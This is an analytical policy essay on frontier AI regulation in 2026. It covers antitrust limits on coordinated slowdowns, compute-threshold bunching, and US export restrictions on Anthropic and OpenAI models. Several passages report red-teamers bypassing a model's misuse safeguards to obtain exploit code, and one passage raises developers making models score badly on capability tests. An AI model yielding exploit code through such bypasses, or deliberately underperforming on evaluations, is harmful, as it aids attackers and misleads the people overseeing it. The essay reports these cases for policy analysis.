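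- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

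Under the accord, an auditor's findings go to the board of the audited company, whereas the chief executives of INPO's member companies saw one another's grades. Rivals may therefore not learn of a weakness that could lead to rules for them all. The signatories and the administration also disagreed about how much the accord had settled. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

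On 30 November Amodei outlined a possible federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI), and a slower pace at the frontier. He wants the law to set a minimum that states could mostly exceed, and says complying with it shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But he considers Anthropic's own safety practices badly inadequate, so he takes little comfort in companies racing to match them while also racing to build superintelligence.

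### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as plain deals to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing harm to competition against benefits to it. A successful private plaintiff can recover three times its losses.

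| What developers do together | Usual position in US law | What increases the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share safety information | Usually lawful | Including prices, release dates or product plans |
| Set common safety standards | Usually lawful if the process is fair | Writing a standard to shut out a rival |
| Ask the government for a rule | Protected, even if the rule would hurt competitors | Lobbying as a sham, or putting pressure on a private body instead |
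| Agree to train or release models more slowly | Probably unlawful without legal authority | The agreement is itself the problem |

Joint lobbying has the strongest protection from antitrust law. In the *Noerr* case of 1961, the Supreme Court found that railways could campaign together for laws that would harm the trucking industry. Developers can therefore ask Congress together for a slowdown, even if each expects to profit from it.

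The antitrust immunity for lobbying governments doesn't extend to lobbying private standards bodies. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with recruits, who helped defeat a proposal to approve plastic conduit by four votes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that one of these companies, Allied Tube, had no immunity, even though many governments routinely adopted the association's code. A developers' body that wrote its standards to exclude open-weight models would also risk antitrust liability.

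Safety is a weak defence for an agreement that directly suppresses competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers prohibited its members from bidding against one another on price, and argued that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, because courts applying the rule of reason don't consider whether competition itself is bad for the public.

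Two car industry cases show why competition authorities are suspicious of rivals that face the same regulation. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, accusing them of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding not to compete on cleaning emissions beyond the legal minimum. Companies that expect the same rule can agree to do no more than it requires, which leaves the public worse off than if they had competed.

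A legal mandate reduces the antitrust risk because each company then obeys the law instead of an agreement. If Congress limited growth in training compute to threefold a year, five developers could all comply without colluding, but a private deal to grow only twofold would still be illegal. The White House accord doesn't provide this protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval of oil companies' price-fixing gave the companies no immunity, because Congress had not authorised it. The accord has the president's signature but isn't a statute, so antitrust law still applies to the signatories' regular meetings.

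The September endorsements quickly led to a lawsuit. Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google (Slashdot, *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs claim the companies coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

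The plaintiffs have to show an agreement, and similar public statements usually aren't enough. The statements contained no terms, and the slowdowns that OpenAI and Anthropic later undertook separately didn't overlap. The earlier private talks help the plaintiffs somewhat, though discussing standards is different from agreeing on a pace. Regulators can still act against a company over its public statements. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Valassis, which printed coupon inserts for newspapers, for using a call with investors to tell its only rival how they could end a price war.

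Amodei concedes in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrower exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill.

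In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of antitrust specialists considered whether a coordinated slowdown would need a special antitrust exemption. Most opposed an exemption and preferred guidance from the agencies, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a plan. One panellist warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) may prevent agencies from weighing safety against competition at all. A business review letter also wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

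Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. Warnings about escaped agents and shared test methods fit comfortably within existing law. A joint limit on the pace of progress most clearly needs legislation.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Companies can also respond to one another without an agreement, through conditions in their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

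Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar clause. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own, since doing so would add little to the total risk. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. The policy that replaced it in February 2026 commits Anthropic to at least match competitors' safety efforts. It also provides for delaying development if Anthropic believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

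Google DeepMind's 2025 framework states that the company's adoption of some measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Under Meta's framework from the same year, one test for restricting a model was whether it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a rival's release of an equally dangerous model could indirectly weaken the case for restricting Meta's.

These clauses keep a careful developer from losing ground when the public wouldn't benefit, but they can also spread one company's carelessness to the rest. Suppose a developer beyond the reach of American law releases, without safeguards, a model that can help make biological weapons. OpenAI could relax its requirements in response, and Google could then cite both companies to justify relaxing its own.

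State law doesn't fully prevent developers from relaxing their safeguards in response to competitors. California requires a large developer to follow its published safety framework, but the developer writes that framework itself. If the framework allows weaker safeguards in response to what competitors do, relaxing them may still count as compliance. A statutory minimum would be firmer because a developer couldn't lower its safeguards below it, whatever its rivals did.

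### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers regulation towards its own interests at the public's expense. Critics of the leading developers point to their requests for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in September that companies seeking both at once set off "all of my alarm bells". He argued that regulations would keep out new competitors and an exemption would then let the established companies work together. He was giving a personal view and didn't name Anthropic, according to Godoy's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse".

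Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley add that a slowdown arranged by the leading developers could freeze their lead, as Olson reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (2026). This is a serious objection to limits on the rate of progress, such as the one Amodei proposes, since a rule that halved everyone's pace would turn a three-month lead into a six-month one. A fixed ceiling on capability would shrink the lead, since the leader would have to stop there while the others caught up.

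The companies would also have influence over their inspectors. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was already ahead and preparing to go public. He expects embedded evaluators either to earn industry salaries or to be paid so little that they leave for industry jobs. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but they work inside banks because the government requires it. Olson reports that sceptics object to METR as an evaluator because of its financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

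Smaller developers' more immediate complaint is that they can't see the federal testing framework their larger rivals have discussed with officials. Developers of open-weight models don't know whether they could submit a model for review, according to Nolan, and some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* notes that companies left out of the briefing would face a complicated choice about taking part.

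Some of the evidence is against regulatory capture. The administration decided to keep the framework secret, so the secrecy doesn't show that the leading developers wrote it in their own favour. The reported exemption for open-weight models could help developers behind the leaders by sparing them a review. The state laws put their heaviest duties on the largest developers, and Amodei opposes both a ban on stricter state rules and protection from lawsuits, which a captured law would probably include.

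Sacks's dare to OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down first is a poor test of their honesty, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma may sincerely want a rule for everyone and still refuse to slow down alone. Anthropic's later six-week delay of pretraining is somewhat stronger evidence of sincerity than its earlier statements, but it could be a small sacrifice for a company that hopes to win much larger restrictions on its competitors.

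Motives can't settle the dispute. Olson reports that the investor Gavin Baker told his followers that Amodei was surely sincere and that the proposals would also be good for Anthropic's business. Nuclear operators had selfish reasons for inspecting one another, yet the public probably benefited. A more useful question is how a proposal would affect companies that had no part in writing it.

A rule that served only the leaders would require measures they had already taken, or restrict products they didn't sell. Mandatory audits are ambiguous by this test, because Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators but its largest rivals would have to adopt them too. A ban on open-weight models would look much more like regulatory capture if a company that sells only closed models proposed it, unless there was separate evidence that open-weight models were dangerous. The case for a common interest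 is stronger when the leaders accept a rule that removes their advantage, such as a fixed ceiling, or agree to let outsiders see and challenge the standard.

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares proposals from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and finds a variety of ideas without clear rules. It argues for governance that includes people outside the industry. The planned standards body will be an early test of whether its founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, want that too. If the body publishes its standards, gives smaller developers a vote and lets someone other than its founders choose the evaluators, the charge of capture will be harder to support. Smaller developers will have good reason to distrust any law that adopts its standards if the founders keep control of the standards, the votes and the choice of evaluators.

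## Incentives to stay just below a threshold

Instead of lobbying against a rule it dislikes, a developer can sometimes avoid the rule by staying below its threshold. A compute threshold creates a notch, a point at which a small increase in the regulated quantity causes a jump in compliance costs. A developer whose largest model took 9.9 × 10^25 operations to train has no duties under California's law, while one whose largest model took 1.01 × 10^26 has to report incidents and publish a report on each new model. If many developers stop just short of the threshold, there will be more models just below it than otherwise expected, a pattern economists call bunching.

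### When stopping short pays

Suppose a developer would train a model with compute c if there were no rule, and c is above the threshold T. Let V(c) be the profit it expects from that model, V(T) the profit from a model that stops at the threshold, and K the cost of complying with the rule. The developer stops at the threshold if

V(c) − V(T) < K.

In a hypothetical example, each doubling of compute above T adds $20 million in profit, and compliance costs $10 million. Half a doubling covers that cost, so only developers planning to use less than about 1.4 times T would stay below the threshold instead. A developer planning to use ten times T would gain about $66 million by exceeding the threshold, far more than the $10 million cost of compliance. In general, if compliance costs K and each doubling adds a in profit, the cut-off is T × 2^(K/a).

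The last column of the table shows how long a developer would wait at the threshold if its planned compute grew fivefold a year.

| Value of each doubling | Compliance cost | Developer stops short if it plans less than | Wait at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $10 million | 1.4 × T | 2.6 months |
| $20 million | $40 million | 4 × T | 10 months |
| $20 million | $100 million | 32 × T | 26 months |
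| $1 billion | $10 million | 1.007 × T | Under 2 days |

Compute notches therefore mainly affect followers. For a leader that earns billions from its models, doubling compute is worth far more than avoiding the paperwork, and its next run may be several times the threshold anyway. The leaders' exposure stays correlated, but the gap between when they and smaller developers cross the threshold widens.

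Much of the compliance cost is also a one-time cost. A developer that has written a safety framework for one model can reuse most of it for the next, so it has little reason to keep later models below the threshold.

### French firms with 49 employees

The best-known evidence on notches comes from French labour law. A firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other things. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied the effect of these rules in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, using firms' tax returns from 1995 to 2007.

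The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases. Among French manufacturers in 2000, however, the number spiked at 49 employees and dropped sharply at 50, the cut-off for additional rules. The smooth pattern resumed only at about 59. By the study's estimates, a firm at the cut-off could earn about €13,900 more by growing from 49 to 59 workers, but the rules would cost it the same amount.

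Firms with 49 employees were also more likely to stay the same size. About 12 per cent had the same number the following year, compared with 4 per cent of firms with 47. Firms just below the threshold were unusually productive for their size, which suggests that some would otherwise have grown. Garicano and colleagues estimated that the rules cost firms above the threshold the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour.

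Much of the spike in French firms reporting 49 employees may come from under-reporting. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated each firm's size from its payroll records, which are hard to falsify because errors bring heavy fines, and the spike disappeared. The share of firms that under-reported their workforce in tax returns rose from about 50 to 70 per cent at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on.

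Under-reporting worked because the declared figure was often the only one unions could see. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25 to 60 per cent when the declared workforce passed 49. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022), a longer paper by the same team, concludes that the threshold may have had only limited effects on firms' growth.

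Garicano and colleagues had also tried payroll data, where the jump was less clear. Their estimate of the cost hardly changed, because it depends mainly on a shortage of firms at every size above the threshold. The two teams therefore disagree about how much real growth the rules prevented, but both find that firms responded to the threshold.

AI developers also calculate their own training compute, the quantity being regulated. A developer slightly above a threshold could leave out failed runs, or the compute it used to generate training data, and report a total slightly below it. Outside estimates of training compute are often off by a factor of two, so they would rarely reveal an understatement of 10 or 20 per cent.

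### American banks near asset thresholds

Banks provide a cleaner test because researchers can compare their sizes before and after a threshold took effect. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 introduced stricter rules for American banks with more than $10 billion in assets, including annual stress tests, supervision by a new consumer regulator and a cap that roughly halved the average fee on debit card payments.

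Liberty Street Economics' *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016) examined quarterly observations of banks with between $9 billion and $11 billion in assets. The share of observations below $10 billion rose from 48 per cent in the five years or so before the Dodd-Frank Act to 77 per cent afterwards. The share of banks just under the threshold that later crossed it and stayed above it for a year fell from 15 to 7 per cent. Banks with $7–9 billion or $11–13 billion showed no similar shift, so the threshold is the most likely explanation.

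Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly. Some later crossed in a single large step. Nicoletti, Iselin and Ballew, in *Bright Lines*, found that banks approaching $10 billion became more likely to buy another bank, and bought larger ones than similar banks had before the act. This makes sense if most of the cost of regulation arises at the threshold, since a bank that has to pay it anyway might as well be much larger. An AI developer that decided to cross the threshold of 10^26 operations would have a similar reason to go well beyond it.

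The costs that caused this behaviour were fairly small. *Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) estimates from the amount of bunching that the rules starting at $10 billion in assets cost banks 0.41 per cent of their annual profits, and that further rules starting at $50 billion cost another 0.11 per cent. Together they cost a bank with $50 billion in assets about $4.2 million a year, of which less than $1 million came from the $50 billion rules. Banks' own estimates were usually much higher, perhaps because they hoped to win looser rules.

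A $50 billion bank would hold back to avoid a cost of $1 million a year because a bank that has chosen its size well loses very little by being slightly smaller. Its last few loans barely pay for themselves. The same could be true of AI developers. Suppose the loss from stopping short grows with the square of the number of doublings given up, so that one doubling costs $20 million and two cost $80 million. A compliance cost of only $100,000 would then keep developers below T if they had planned to exceed it by up to 5 per cent. With the constant $20 million per doubling assumed earlier, the same compliance cost would affect only those planning to exceed T by up to 0.3 per cent. Even cheap rules can therefore cause some bunching just below the threshold.

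Fewer banks seem to bunch just below a threshold once it is removed. Under a framework that American regulators finalised in 2019, stricter rules for large banks began at $100 billion instead of $50 billion, with further steps at $250 billion and $700 billion. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) found less bunching below $50 billion afterwards, and banks crossed that level about twice as often. New bunching appeared below $100 billion and, less clearly, below $250 billion, though several banks crossed the new thresholds.

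### Chips designed to fit export limits

When a rule is close to a ban, crossing the threshold means losing a large market. A company that can precisely control the regulated quantity may then profit more from making a considerably worse product that stays below the threshold, as Nvidia did with its chips for China.

American export rules from October 2022 restricted chips based partly on their interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The limit was 600 gigabytes per second, the speed of Nvidia's A100. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* reports that Nvidia released the A800 for China with a speed of 400 gigabytes per second and almost no other changes from the A100. HotHardware wondered whether Nvidia had left room for a version with a speed of 500 the next year.

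A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, dropped interconnect bandwidth as a criterion. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the new rule added "performance density" and that the changes were meant to counter workarounds. CRN's *Why Nvidia’s A800 Workstation GPU Uses A Chip Originally Made For China* reports that Nvidia had to stop selling the A800 in China. Nvidia then designed three more chips, the H20, L20 and L2, which the research firm SemiAnalysis described as "perfectly straddling the line" on peak performance and performance density.

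The government later required a licence for the H20 too. The think tank IFP calculated that the B30A, a more recent candidate for export, would exceed the export thresholds by more than 18 times. Selling a chip like that would depend on officials raising or waiving the limits rather than on designing the chip to stay below them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) made it harder to design chips for China that fall just below a threshold. It allowed case-by-case approval of exports to China for chips below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth, but only if the chips were already on sale in the United States and independent American laboratories had checked their specifications. Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, so a chip designed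 only for China would have a quota of zero.

A similar cycle is possible with AI models, because a developer chooses the size of a training run in advance. But the state laws require only reports, frameworks and, in Illinois, audits, so they give developers much less reason to design around them than a ban gave Nvidia.

### Is there bunching among AI models?

At least one model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, falls just below the EU's threshold, by an estimated 3 per cent. But one model isn't enough to establish bunching, and DeepSeek might have stopped there for other reasons, such as a shortage of chips. Estimates differ on whether OpenAI's GPT-4.5 crossed California's threshold.

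Bunching would be hard to detect even if it were common, because there are so few models. Suppose that without a rule, 20 models would use between half and twice the threshold compute, spread evenly by number of doublings, with ten on each side of the threshold. In the invented example, the five models planned at between T and 1.4 times T would stop at the threshold, leaving 15 at or below it and five above. Chance alone would put at least 15 there only 2 per cent of the time, so this would be fairly good evidence of bunching. With eight models, the same behaviour would leave six at or below the threshold and two above, and chance would put at least six there 14 per cent of the time.

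Those figures apply only if researchers know exactly how much compute each model took. If they have only rough estimates, about half of the models that stopped at the threshold will seem to be above it. The 15–5 split would then look more like 13–7, even if the estimates for all the other models were exact. Chance alone would put at least 13 of 20 models below the threshold 13 per cent of the time.

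Researchers studying bank regulation have run into the same problem. The Cleveland Fed could not test the $700 billion threshold because only six banks had between $600 billion and $800 billion in assets.

Comparing models from before and after a rule took effect is also difficult because the frontier moves fast. If a developer's largest run grows fivefold a year, it will go from half of any fixed threshold to double it in about ten months. Smaller models will keep appearing near the threshold after that, but small models normally outnumber large ones, so having more models below the threshold than above it isn't necessarily a response to the rule.

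Regulators have better data than the public, but mainly about models above the threshold. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 operations doesn't have to notify the EU or explain its compute estimate. To detect bunching, the European Commission would need comparable figures for models just below the threshold.

### Getting more capability from less training

Liberty Street Economics points out that bunching isn't necessarily bad. If very large banks endanger the financial system, a rule that discourages growth may do some good. Similarly, if more training compute makes models more dangerous, some developers staying below the threshold could be useful. The benefit is much smaller if they can reach the same capability in another way.

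One way to stay below a compute threshold is to use compute more efficiently. *Beyond FLOPs*, a law-firm article by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, gives several examples, including mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only part of the network. Google DeepMind's Griffin performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as much text.

Distillation relies on computation already done by whoever trained the original model. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a company might use it to avoid the EU's threshold. The company trains a large "teacher" model that it never offers in Europe, then uses it to train a nearly as capable "student" with less than 10^25 operations and sells only the student there. This would not work in California, where training the teacher is enough to bring the company under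 the law. A follower that distilled a rival's model would not have to train a large teacher.

Developers can also build on models they already have. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that enlarging a trained model and continuing to train it, instead of starting again, saves 20 to 76 per cent of the compute. They find that fine-tuning produces a statistically significant improvement in performance once it uses about 14 per cent as much compute as the original training.

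Finally, a model can use more compute per answer, for example by working through a problem at length or trying many solutions. For mathematics and programming, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100,000 to a million times more compute per answer can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. If an answer normally costs a hundredth of a cent, using 100,000 times more compute raises the cost to $10. That is too expensive for an ordinary chatbot, but an attacker looking for one serious software flaw might pay it. A model below the threshold could therefore be dangerous when a few users spend heavily on it, even if it is harmless in ordinary use.

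All these techniques make it more attractive to stop at the threshold, T. In the invented example, a developer planning to use twice the threshold compute gains $20 million by crossing T and pays $10 million to comply, so it crosses. If distillation let it build a model at T that earned only $8 million less than the larger one, it would stop there, because the extra earnings would no longer cover the cost of complying. Leading developers are less able to use distillation this way because nobody else has a better model for them to copy.

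### How legislators have responded

Lawmakers have tried to close these gaps mainly by counting more of the work that goes into a model. The EU and California include fine-tuning in the total. New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, also covered models distilled from a covered model, according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, and a bill in Arizona used the same criteria. New York has since amended its law, so the original wording shows what legislators can do but may not match what the law now requires.

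Counting fine-tuning compute toward a threshold can discourage safety work. A developer that finishes pre-training at 98 per cent of the threshold has only 2 per cent left for further training, including training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn warn that models may be more error-prone and biased if developers stop training them at a threshold. This problem is most likely to affect the few developers who benefit from staying below the threshold, and they could avoid it by planning a slightly smaller pre-training run.

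Another approach is to update the threshold. The AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and Harned notes that the act gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, which makes staying just below it less attractive. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027.

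A May 2024 draft of SB 1047, a California bill that was later vetoed, covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, as Pistillo and Villalobos recount. Developers could not have avoided this test through efficiency gains or distillation, but they would have had to predict a model's performance to know whether the law applied. The final version of the bill returned to fixed amounts of compute and money.

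Some rules use a lower threshold in fields where smaller models could be dangerous. The US Treasury's restrictions on investment in Chinese AI prohibit certain deals involving models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but the limit is 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

A capability threshold avoids the problem of efficient training because it is based on what the model can do. Developers could still try to stay below it, for instance by removing material about hacking from the training data. That would achieve the rule's purpose if it made the model less able to attack computer systems, but the danger would remain if the developer only made the model score badly on the tests. Because the federal cyber tests are secret, it is harder to aim just below the threshold, but a developer trying to comply also can't tell how close its model is.

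## What happens to a model's release when it crosses a threshold

A developer whose model crosses a threshold may only have to publish another report, or it may lose the right to offer the model to the public. A deployment cliff is a large change in who may use a model, or when, that results from a small change in its measured capability or legal status. Suppose anyone may use a model that scores below 70 on a test of hacking ability, but only 100 approved organisations may use one that scores higher or exactly 70. A model that scores 69 could then have millions of users, while access to one that scores 71 would be limited to those 100 organisations, although the two are about equally dangerous. The threshold is also a notch for the developer, which would lose most of its sales by crossing it.

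Many delays have other causes. A company may hold a model back because it lacks the chips to serve it, which is a commercial decision, or because it considers the model unsafe. Anthropic initially judged Mythos too dangerous to release (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*), and OpenAI slowed the launch of Astra in August because of the model's cyber abilities. Both companies could have reversed those decisions themselves the next day, but a company at a deployment cliff needs someone else's permission. The distinction is less clear when a company restricts a model because officials have asked it to, as OpenAI did in June 2026.

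### The restrictions of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cyber security. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model but Fable has much stronger safeguards against misuse.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive called the Treasury secretary and other officials about the finding. According to David Sacks, the White House asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem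 or withdraw Fable 5, and Amodei declined.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence to give access to either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026).

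The order left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking access from other countries would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreigners living in the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that customers build models into their own tools and automated agents, so a foreign employee may use a model without logging in to it. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

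Anthropic argued that the bypass revealed nothing special about Fable. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws found in the demonstration as few, minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. The company later reported that its older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

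Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it had some outside support. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the government's action, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Sacks, however, thought the bypass made a cyber weapon usable.

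Anthropic's comparison shows that this bypass added little, but it doesn't establish that Fable's safeguards would withstand others. Wheatley reports that testers at Britain's AI Security Institute found a bypass within hours that drew harmful answers to single questions. After two more days, it sometimes worked for tasks with several steps. That seems more worrying than Amazon's result, but there is no evidence that it prompted the order.

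Two weeks later, the restrictions reached a second company. On 26 June, OpenAI announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that its new flagship would go first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. AsiaOne puts the number at about 20. Officials approved each partner individually, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026).

Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it could restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) attributes the change to a second Commerce Department letter, seen by Reuters. Zimmermann's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (2026) reports that Lutnick had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place". The second letter did not change Fable 5's status.

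The version with fewer safeguards therefore became available again first, while the version designed for the public remained unavailable. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model. Even with a more dangerous tool, a vetted operator of critical infrastructure is less likely to attack someone than an anonymous member of the public is.

The department lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an additional safeguard. OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated it. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a back-and-forth in which officials raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. Mythos 5 was still limited to a narrow set of American organisations.

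Fable's users lost access for 19 days, and the first Mythos partners to regain access did so after 14. OpenAI released Sol to the public 13 days after its preview, but it might have staged the release anyway, because it also cited Sol's jump in capability as a reason for caution. From 26 June to 1 July, the public could use neither company's newest flagship.

### The legal basis

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. With such a letter, the Commerce Department privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions he relied on:

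- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia

Neither provision is likely to cover the use of a model on Anthropic's servers. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that remote use of cloud software wasn't an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export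 controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

The department could argue that access amounts to release because a foreign developer can distil a model from its outputs. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds with an analogy to ordinary software. The rule on exports to foreigners inside the country excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. If that doesn't make object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation is a weak reason to treat access to a model as one.

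A better argument for the government is that some answers may be controlled technology. The regulations cover information necessary to develop certain items, and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested that this might include instructions for a cyberattack. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he considered the government's legal framework plausible on its face, but he was writing before Bloomberg published the letter, in which Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and named no particular kind of answer.

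The order's geographic scope also fits poorly with section 744.22, which concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, because the order covered citizens of every foreign country, including allies. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern about foreign military intelligence some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using that concern to justify a worldwide licence requirement.

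Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never have to decide whether access to a model is an export.

OpenAI faced no comparable order. The White House order of 2 June provided for voluntary cooperation, and its early-access framework didn't yet exist. OpenAI could presumably have refused the request, but the Commerce Department had just made OpenAI's main rival withdraw two models. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, observes that voluntary frameworks may in practice require coercive tools. An export letter is such a tool, even if a court would eventually have struck it down, because a developer loses customers long before a judge rules.

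### Whether officials applied a threshold

The June action at first affected only Anthropic. Lutnick's letter named two of the company's models, and Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how its models could be used. The defence secretary publicly celebrated the June order.

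Eleven days after Rozenshtein's article, OpenAI's launch was under restriction too, so hostility to Anthropic can't be the whole explanation. Sol's abilities probably mattered more. OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with the preview version of Mythos on a software exploitation benchmark while producing about a third as much text.

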